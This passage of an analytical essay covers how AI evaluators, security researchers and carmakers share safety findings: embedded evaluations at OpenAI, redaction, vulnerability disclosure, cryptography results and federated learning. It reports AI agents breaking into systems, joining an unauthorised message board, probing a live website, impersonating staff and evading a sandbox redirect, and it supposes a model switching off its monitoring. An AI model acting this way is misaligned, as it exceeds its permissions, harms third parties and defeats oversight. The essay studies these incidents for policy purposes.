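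OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Its protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which presumably address the fear of leaks to rivals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the two evaluators' terms in detail. Some of Apollo's terms appear in its own posts, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

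| | OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Transluce's pilot | Apollo Research's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early versions of models, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Six weeks on site with selected models, tests and transcripts | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers |
| What OpenAI may keep out | Anything confidential, including results from unreleased models | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results from internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
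| What the evaluator may say about the limits | The contract's terms are themselves confidential | What access OpenAI refused, and whether cuts affected the conclusions | How cuts affected the conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess |

The right to describe the limits is the clearest improvement on 2025. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

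Transluce must first take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI. The dispute can then go up to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. It oversees the company independently of management, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, and nobody outside OpenAI can overrule it.

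The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a serious restriction because developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was internal, and OpenAI let METR write about that model in August. Under Transluce's terms, a similar discovery would go to the committee but not to the public.

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

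### When the evidence is also the secret

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, can contain evidence that the model knowingly broke a rule, but a competitor could also train its own model on that text. Knowing how much computing power is behind a model helps outsiders judge how fast its abilities may grow, but it also helps rivals work out what they would have to spend to match it.

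An evaluator can often publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Suppose it finds that a company's monitoring software missed one forbidden action in ten. Readers would learn almost nothing from that figure about how the company builds models, though they might learn a lot from the underlying transcripts. Anthropic defends embedded evaluation on the grounds that evaluators see what the company can't publish, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

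Some conclusions are valuable in themselves, however. If a new training method made a model more deceptive, competitors who use a similar method need to know, but the evaluator can't warn them usefully without revealing something about it. The developer's objection is fair in this case, and the evaluator may have to describe the fault more vaguely than other engineers would like.

### A report with its cuts marked

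METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face break-in, shows how much a reader can learn from a redacted evaluation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back to examine more data. METR took no payment, but it used free model access from OpenAI that it valued at roughly $400,000.

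OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

Most of the cuts METR describes are narrow. OpenAI removed some figures about the amount of data and part of one agent's name. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' chains of thought, whereas METR's private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the models'.

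Readers can therefore check whether METR's argument is coherent and see where evidence is missing, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. METR counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, and confirming that number would require the messages and transcripts, which OpenAI holds. Claims about why the agents acted are even harder to check, because they depend on which passages METR chose to quote. The statement about redactions mainly helps readers who trust METR's judgement of what was important.

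The scope limited the report more than the redactions did. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. Rules about redaction can't remove such limits on what an evaluator may investigate. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from the data, and METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it said were often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

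METR also disclosed that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its decisions while drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke its access and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges the ties. None of this makes its findings wrong, and a report that discloses its compromises deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But an evaluator that needs companies to invite it back may soften a report even if no company asks it to.

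### Two accounts of one failed test

Evaluators also have accidents. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes one from October, when the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They probed for hidden pages, attempted a common kind of database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they identified it as a copy and twice returned to the real one.

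Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, although nobody had been harmed and no regulator required a report. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

Neely thinks each organisation behaved well because it knew that the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Still, his explanation is plausible. Epoch ran the website and Trajectory ran the agents, so each, unlike METR, could describe the event without the other's permission, and each could contradict a false statement by the other. Neither had a frontier model's design to protect.

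When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, no other organisation has its own records of the incident. An embedded evaluator may be the only outsider who knows, so its right to publish matters most in these cases. The full reporting that Epoch calls for would make little difference there unless it were required of the developer as well as the evaluator.

### Who should have the last word on a cut

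The evaluators' side accepts that some information should stay secret. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several people who work for evaluators. Its conditions would let companies redact material through a time-limited process to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators would otherwise keep full editorial control. The two sides disagree mainly about who decides whether a passage qualifies for redaction.

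Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring in 3 of 1,000 runs, after the developer adopted a new training method. The developer wants the evaluator to leave the method, the rate and the fact that the model exists out of its published report.

If the evaluator could publish a short summary that the developer can't edit, the public would at least learn that a model had disabled its monitoring and whether the evaluator thought the safeguards adequate. This is the simplest remedy, and it stops a company from using redactions to hide bad news. The developer could check the summary for secrets before publication, but someone else would have to rule on any objection. Readers would get a verdict with little evidence, however, and a nervous developer might give evaluators less access.

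A neutral reviewer could resolve the objection. The developer would give a reason for each cut, as drug companies must when they ask the European Medicines Agency for redactions, and the reviewer would compare the cut and uncut versions. The reviewer would probably keep the training method secret and release the rate, because the rate wouldn't help rivals build a model. EPA's experience with chemical companies suggests that these reviews would be worthwhile. But few people understand AI research and don't depend on AI companies for income, so reviewers would be hard to find. Developers would also have to trust one more outsider with their secrets.

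Giving a regulator the full version avoids most arguments about wording. Officials could read the transcripts, question the developer and, if the law allowed it, order changes. In the United States, FOIA's Exemption 4 would probably protect the report's commercial secrets from disclosure. But the public would have to trust officials to act, and the FAA had years of warnings about helicopters near Reagan National before the collision.

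Publishing a summary and giving officials the full version works better than doing either alone. Officials who have the evidence can tell whether the summary is fair, and a published warning makes that evidence harder for them to ignore. A neutral reviewer would then be needed only for the passages still in dispute. These arrangements could begin as contracts, but a developer can decline to renew a contract after an unwelcome report, so evaluators will be secure only if a law guarantees their access.

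## Safety knowledge that is dangerous to publish

Some safety knowledge would be risky to publish even if the company holding it had no competitors. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards helps the engineers who repair them, but also anyone who wants to misuse the model. This reason for secrecy applies equally to companies, universities and government laboratories. Unlike a commercial reason, it may disappear once engineers have repaired the safeguards.

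### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguishes several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous fact that is already available.

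Redaction works best against data hazards, because an editor can remove the details and keep the lesson, but it doesn't help much when the lesson itself is dangerous. Even if a company only announces that it is withholding something, others can learn where to look.

Most knowledge about car crashes poses little danger if published. For example, nobody could do much harm by knowing that a Cruise car mistook a frontal impact for a side collision. The danger is far greater for flaws in widely used software, ways around an AI model's safeguards, and tests that show how to get dangerous help from a model.

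### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing dangerous knowledge can prevent more harm than it causes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, including whether adequate defences are possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing anyway.

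An example shows how these factors interact. Suppose a software flaw exposes 1,000 systems, and attackers who learn of it will reach every unprotected system. If the finder publishes before a fix exists, 200 owners can protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature. If the finder waits for a fix, 900 owners install it in time, but attackers may discover the flaw during the wait. The table gives the average number of systems attackers would reach.

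| What the finder does | Attackers rarely find flaws themselves | Attackers often find flaws themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 300 (30% chance of discovery) | 900 (90% chance) |
| Publishes at once | 800 | 800 |
| Reports privately, publishes after the fix | 145 (5% chance during the wait) | 325 (25% chance) |

Waiting for the fix before publishing is best in both columns. Staying silent is better than publishing immediately only when attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. If no defence existed, publishing would expose all 1,000 systems, so staying silent would be better however skilled the attackers were.

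Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but warn that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion without showing that it holds for AI. One reason it may not is that faults in AI can be harder to fix. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, so its developer may have to retrain it or add a filter, and a slightly different request may still get through. If the developer has released the weights, it can't repair the copies that other people have downloaded. Updating a model also won't protect people from someone it has already told how to make a weapon.

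These differences are matters of degree. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a known jailbreak for all its users at once, which is easier than persuading thousands of companies to install an update. Publishing the jailbreak after that could be fairly safe. But it may still work on a rival's model, which is a reason to warn rivals first, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum do.

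Since 2020, AI has also made flaws in ordinary software easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Attackers can use such models too, so keeping a flaw secret now offers less protection, as in the right-hand column of the table. Defenders benefit from the models only if they can repair the flaws found.

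### Private report, repair, publication

The last row of the table describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers about the flaw, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out Anthropic's version.

A human researcher generally confirms the flaw first. Anthropic then sends the maintainers a private report, labelled as the work of AI, and includes a possible fix if it has one. If the maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it will publish when the time limit expires.

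Anthropic aims to share details of a software flaw when a fix comes out or a time limit expires, whichever is sooner. The limit has been 90 days. For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, it will usually be 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, and maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. But Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

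The deadline stops a software maker from keeping an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely. Even if nobody repairs the flaw, users eventually learn of the danger and can stop using the product. However, Anthropic may sometimes publish a flaw before a fix exists. Anthropic sensibly allows itself exceptions for unusually difficult repairs, though each exception gives the finder more discretion over what the public knows.

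Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are finding flaws faster. In the example, a long wait increases the chance that attackers find the flaw first. But publishing before most owners have a fix also does harm. If only 500 of the 1,000 owners had protected themselves when the finder published, the 325 in the last row would become 625.

### When discovery outruns repair

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. According to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), by 2 November Anthropic had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including 3,225 that the firms had not checked. Maintainers had fixed 629.

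In May, the dashboard had shown 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November, the share of reported flaws with a fix had doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Part of this backlog is ordinary delay. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted about 2,100 reported but unfixed flaws in early September, so more than half of those unfixed in November had probably not yet reached the 90-day limit. Even fixed flaws remain a risk to users who have not installed the fix.

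A later count by VulnCheck, the security firm where Patrick Garrity works, looks much worse for Anthropic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The 629 figure is the better measure of repairs.

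Anthropic's count of duplicate flaws jumped from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the jump shows that Anthropic counted many flaws twice. VulnCheck thinks it shows other people finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That would be important evidence of rediscovery, but the count doesn't include other people's findings.

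VulnCheck's other evidence is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. Sorting these reports takes skilled maintainers time they could have spent on repairs. Since late October, according to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Handling reports in private had become too much work for flaws that could do little damage.

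Attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. Most may not have been useful to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time. The count is weak evidence about the thousands of findings that nobody has yet catalogued.

The backlog makes it harder to argue that finding flaws is a benefit in itself. In May, Anthropic was already describing people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck. Another thousand reports would do little for an overworked project, while a tested repair or money for another programmer could help it a great deal. Anthropic's promise to agree on a manageable pace with each project is useful for the same reason, though anyone else who finds a flaw can exploit it until it is repaired.

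For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full report. Nobody can work out the report from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the company has changed the text. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, and nobody can check it if Anthropic never releases the report.

### The lattice results

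Anthropic took a different approach with a discovery in lattice cryptography, which protects data using mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers designed it to resist quantum computers, which could break much of the older encryption still in use. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use module lattices, whose extra structure makes them efficient but may give attackers more to exploit.

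On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), it also shared them with the US government. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

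The main result is a faster quantum attack on some module-lattice problems. For a fixed number of components, the number of steps in the attack grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each component. If that multiple is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas growth like 2^n would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512. Larger components therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

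These figures illustrate only how the amount of computation grows. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, far more than older attacks that are already impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping n at 256, so the new growth rate doesn't directly apply to them. Ryan (2026) likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

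Publication was reasonable because attackers can't use the result today, while defenders need years to change their encryption. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant systems. The main objection is that publication gives hostile researchers a starting point for improving the attack, which CIRG expects somebody to do soon, but it also helps the people who must choose systems that will be used for decades.

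The expert assessment made publication safer. Someone who knew only that AI had found an attack on quantum-resistant cryptography might have postponed the switch from older systems. CIRG explained that this would be a mistake because the older systems take far fewer quantum resources to break. It recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. The group had only two weeks and used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would need, but other cryptographers can now check both the result and the estimate.

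CIRG also asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Companies have little reason to announce failed attacks, but an organisation choosing its encryption would benefit from knowing about them. Attackers could use the same results to avoid wasting time on resistant systems, but that risk is small compared with the risk of publishing an attack that works.

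### A warning without the method

Two days after the lattice release, US security agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

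Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and didn't affect the new standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

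This warning could be useful without the attack method, because owners can replace the old cryptography without knowing how the attack works. But without the method, outsiders can't judge how urgent the change is. The NSA's guidance lists encryption methods to remove, with no claim that anyone has broken or weakened them. The announcement is also an attention hazard, because other researchers learn from it that there is something to find.

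Others may discover a weakness even if its finder keeps it secret. The two companies made their discoveries separately, and a similar case occurred earlier in the year. In June, Anthropic privately told the designers of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, about an attack on it, and in July it published the attack in coordination with them. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route, using an OpenAI model. No deployed system depended on HAWK, but the case suggests that keeping such weaknesses secret protects systems only temporarily.

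The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing research, partly because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so benefits from investment in cryptography, but her argument fits the evidence from both pairs of discoveries.

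### What rival states could share

Governments have to decide what to tell rival states as well as what to publish. In the early 1960s, American officials shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes four criteria for judging whether joint AI safety research is too risky, and applies them to four areas of research. The criteria are whether the joint research would make the most advanced AI more capable in dangerous ways, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, such as by inserting a hidden backdoor.

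| Area | A safer thing to share | A riskier thing to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about AI systems | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Access to data centres, which could reveal their security systems |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed practices for national security |
| Infrastructure | General software for running safety tests | Computing power that a rival could use to build harmful systems |
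| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of hacking ability, or ways to draw out a model's best performance |

Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation on verification and protocols to be less challenging than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, but don't rank the areas within each pair. Verification mostly confirms what a country has already claimed, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for many purposes. Evaluations are risky because a technique that reveals what a model can do may also make it more capable. For example, evaluators used the instruction to "think step by step" to get better answers from models, and some developers later built it into their products.

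The ranking covers the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, and it is based on the researchers' judgement rather than measurements. The risks also seem to vary at least as much within each area as between areas. Sharing a test for biased answers is probably safer than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre, even though the ranking treats evaluations as riskier than verification. A government would therefore do better to apply the four criteria to each proposed exchange than to approve or reject a whole area.

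For example, giving a rival the attack methods from the December cryptography findings would clearly fail the test about opportunities for harm, but advising it to adopt the new public standards would pass. That advice would also help protect internet systems that people everywhere use.

### When a security claim hides a commercial motive

Companies can also cite security to hide embarrassing information. For example, California's law allows redactions to protect public safety, and a developer could use that ground to redact the finding that its monitoring software missed one forbidden action in ten. An attacker might exploit the gap, but customers might also leave if they knew about it. Someone who sees only the redaction can't tell which possibility worried the company more.

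An official or outside reviewer could start by asking what the passage would let an attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise. A description of a way past the monitoring would clearly help an attacker. If the passage gives only the failure rate, the company would have trouble explaining how an attacker could use that figure, although a customer would want to know it.

It also matters whom the company has told. A developer that fears misuse has a strong reason to warn the people who could repair the weakness, including competitors whose models may share it, while one that wants to protect its reputation or its lead has a reason to tell nobody. Real security concerns are usually temporary, so the company should be able to say what would make publication safe, such as a repair or a date. If it still objects after everyone has installed the repair, it needs another justification.

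A claim that a model is dangerous can also advertise the model's abilities. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said it had found thousands of serious flaws but published little evidence, and VulnCheck wondered whether the project was an "overhyped marketing campaign". The question was fair, because Anthropic stood to gain from the claim and had a security reason not to prove it. The ledger and the outside firms' reviews have since answered part of the criticism. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, because it sells data about software flaws. These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims, but not to assume they're false.

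The companies' December statement does well on most of these questions. An attacker could clearly use the methods, and the companies told the government and publicly recommended a remedy that doesn't depend on buying their products. The agencies issued their own warning, so the companies probably didn't invent the danger for publicity. But the companies didn't say when they would release the methods, and they published no independent assessment like the one that accompanied the lattice results. Outside cryptographers could write one under a promise of secrecy and publish only how serious they think the weaknesses are and how quickly people need to act.

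## Sharing a safety lesson without sharing the data

The cryptography warning of December 2026 gave system owners instructions without revealing how the attacks worked. Similarly, engineers have developed several techniques that are meant to let a company share a lesson from its crash records while keeping its recordings, labels and models to itself. Sandhaus and colleagues recommend such tools because companies worry most about revealing how they design their cars.

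| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What can still leak | Use on real safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario sharing | A crash or near-crash | A description that any company can simulate | Which situations worry the contributor | Yes, from accident and insurance records |
| Federated learning | Records that stay on each company's computers | A common model | The mix of records, sometimes their content | A Swedish hospital pilot; driving companies have worked on it |
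| Secure environment or data intermediary | Records and an approved question | A checked answer | Facts that someone can infer from several answers | Yes, in aviation and for car safety features |
| Shared test | Each company's system | A score | Where the system is weak | Yes, with public collections of unusual road scenes |

### Turning a crash into a scenario

The University of Warwick's *Test Scenario* describes a scenario as a virtual "what if" situation that covers the surroundings, the conditions and the behaviour of everyone on the road. A scenario doesn't depend on the technology inside the car, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025). A company can therefore run a rival's scenario without knowing anything about the rival's sensors or software.

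Suppose a van turns across a motorcyclist's path on a wet night. The rider falls and slides into the next lane, 28 metres in front of a self-driving car travelling at 45 km/h. The car's software has seen few people lying down, mistakes him for debris and brakes too late. The company could share the crash like this:

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Road | A junction with one lane in each direction | The city, street and date |
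| Conditions | Darkness and a wet surface | The video and lidar recordings |
| Road users | A van, a motorcyclist and an approaching car | Names, faces, number plates and the company |
| Movements | The van turns, and the rider falls, slides into the car's lane and lies still | The exact path of each |
| Numbers | A speed of 30 to 60 km/h and a gap of 15 to 40 metres | The actual speed and gap |
| The car's technology | Nothing | The sensor layout, labels, software version and repair |

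The ranges turn one crash into 60 tests if they cover four speeds, five gaps and three body positions, though no car could pass all of them. With a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 22 metres to stop from 45 km/h and 36 metres from 60 km/h. At the slower speed it could stop before reaching the rider, but at the higher speed it would hit him unless it could steer around him, however good its software was. A United Nations regulation requires automated cars to avoid causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that researchers still need to work out which collisions a competent human driver could prevent.

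A scenario can also leave out the detail that caused the failure. If the simulator shows the rider in bright clothing, another company's software may recognise him, even though it would miss a rider in dark, wet leather. The company sharing the scenario could add that its software mistook a person for debris, which would help other engineers look for the same fault but reveal more about its own system.

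A single crash also cannot show how common the danger is. To estimate a car's overall risk, engineers multiply each scenario's frequency by the chance of a crash and the severity of the harm, then add up the results. The frequencies have to come from continuous records of many kilometres of driving, which companies rarely share.

### An existing library

The largest public collection of scenarios is the Safety Pool database, run by a research group at the University of Warwick in England. It held more than 250,000 scenarios when Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's work on testing automated vehicles, described it in *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023). The University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment* now reports more than 270,000.

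Some of the scenarios come from accident databases, insurance claims and recorded driving. Others come from engineers who study a system's design to work out how it could fail. Khastgir did not say how many came from developers' own crash records, so the library's size is weak evidence that companies are sharing their failures.

Anyone who enrols can use the public section. An organisation needs credits to get scenarios from the restricted section, and it earns them by contributing its own scenarios and can't buy them. The database's managers score each contribution for uniqueness and validity. This resembles the contributor-only pool in the six-firm model, and the scoring addresses the worry that members will submit worthless scenarios. But an unusual scenario isn't necessarily important, and a company could earn credits by inventing unusual situations while withholding the common one its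 cars can't handle.

Participation is hard to measure. Khastgir mentioned more than 500 enrolled organisations, but the University of Warwick's page gives a figure of over 150 that have signed up. The two figures may use different definitions, and neither shows how many organisations contribute. The university also lets organisations keep private libraries, so some may use the database mainly to store their own work.

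Other libraries cover the Netherlands, France, Germany and Japan, often in different formats. A European project called SUNRISE has developed a way to search several libraries from one access point, so a company could find foreign scenarios without every library adopting the same format. SUNRISE's successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well a set of scenarios covers the conditions a car is designed for.

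### Training a common model

Federated learning lets companies train one model while each keeps its own records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the method at Google for data on people's phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants. They train it on their own data and send back the changed weights. The server averages these and starts the next round with the result:

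new weight = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here K is the number of participants, w₁ is the weight after the first participant's training, n₁ is that participant's number of records, and n is the total number of records. Suppose three companies have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 images of people lying on the road, and after training, their values for one weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new weight is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The server repeats this calculation for every weight in the model.

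The companies might get a model that recognises fallen riders better than any model they could have trained alone. But they would have to agree on the model's design and on what counts as a fallen rider, and a model trained on one company's lidar data may be of little use to a company that relies on cameras. Engineers also can't easily learn a lesson by reading the model's weights, as they could by reading a scenario.

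One interviewee told Sandhaus and colleagues that his company was already working on federated learning. The interviewees called partnerships that use this method "untrusted collaborations". They reported improvements of 30 to 40 percent from similar methods in healthcare, but had no comparable result from rival carmakers.

### What the updates reveal

The server never receives the records, but the updates it receives depend on them. McMahan and colleagues noted in their original paper that, for example, an update to a simple model that tracks which words appear can reveal exactly which words someone typed. Attackers have since developed a more general method called gradient inversion. They guess an image, calculate the update it would produce, and keep adjusting the guess until its update resembles the real one.

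Reconstructing images from shared model updates may be difficult with the kind of software that carmakers use. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on three object detectors, which locate things in an image. All three resisted it when participants trained them in the normal way, but one became vulnerable when participants used a setting normally meant for running a finished model. Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images is improbable in modern, well-optimised systems. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software, but they made their attack stronger than earlier ones to avoid false reassurance.

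Their conclusion assumes that the server doesn't change the model to extract more information and that the attacker has no image generator trained on similar pictures. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker such a generator and let the server choose the model's design. The server added adjustable values that help show where each part of an image belongs. The participants changed only a small set of weights, which should have made reconstruction harder. Yet on tiny test images, the new design improved on an earlier attack by about 10 decibels, cutting the squared error by roughly 90 percent.

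A carmaker has plenty of road images to train a generator on, so a federation shouldn't let one member both run the server and design the model. Participants can also check a model before training it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a statistical test for suspicious changes to a model's weights and disputes the view that malicious servers are an insurmountable threat. But such a test might not help against Badiya and colleagues' method, because the server's operator discloses the model's design and can justify it by pointing to better performance.

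Text appears easier to recover than images. *SOMP* (2026) reconstructed film reviews from updates to GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model, with word-matching scores above 95 percent, even when participants made up to 20 training passes over their data before sending an update. A federation that trained on written incident reports would therefore need stronger protection than one that trained an object detector.

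Companies may worry less about revealing individual images than about revealing what their data contain overall. In *Whispers of Data*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) simulated many participants with different mixes of data and trained a model to infer a real participant's mix from that participant's updates. For a carmaker, the mix could show that a third of its difficult cases involve people lying on the road. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that general facts about a dataset seldom expose the individuals in it, but the company may still want to hide those facts.

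Adding random noise to the updates offers some protection but makes the model worse. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, moving from moderate to strong noise cut accuracy from about 86 to 50 percent, yet the attacker's estimate still put only about 13 percent of the records in the wrong category, up from 7 percent. Companies that can't accept such a loss of accuracy may have to use little noise. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the noise needed in industrial federations often removes the gain in accuracy that justified joining. It proposes identifying participants who try to extract information and dealing with them under the federation's rules.

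Another defence, secure aggregation, uses cryptography to reveal only the combined update to the server. It works poorly for very small groups. If only two companies take part and each knows how many records the other has, either can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's. Larger groups aren't completely safe either. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) includes an attack that infers properties of participants' data from the shared model despite secure aggregation.

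Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might reveal sensitive information, and the providers did not extend the pilot. Valadi and colleagues cite this as an example of how poor understanding of the risk of leaks can stop useful work, but they ran their tests on images, so their results don't establish whether the regulator was wrong about patient records.

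### Bringing the question to the data

A data intermediary can keep the records in a secure computing environment and let outsiders submit questions. A researcher might first write her analysis using invented records in the same format. The intermediary then checks her code, runs it on the real data and inspects the results before releasing them. She could learn how often cars brake late for people on the ground without seeing any recordings. MITRE plays a similar role in data-sharing schemes for airlines and carmakers, although the schemes' members decide which studies to run.

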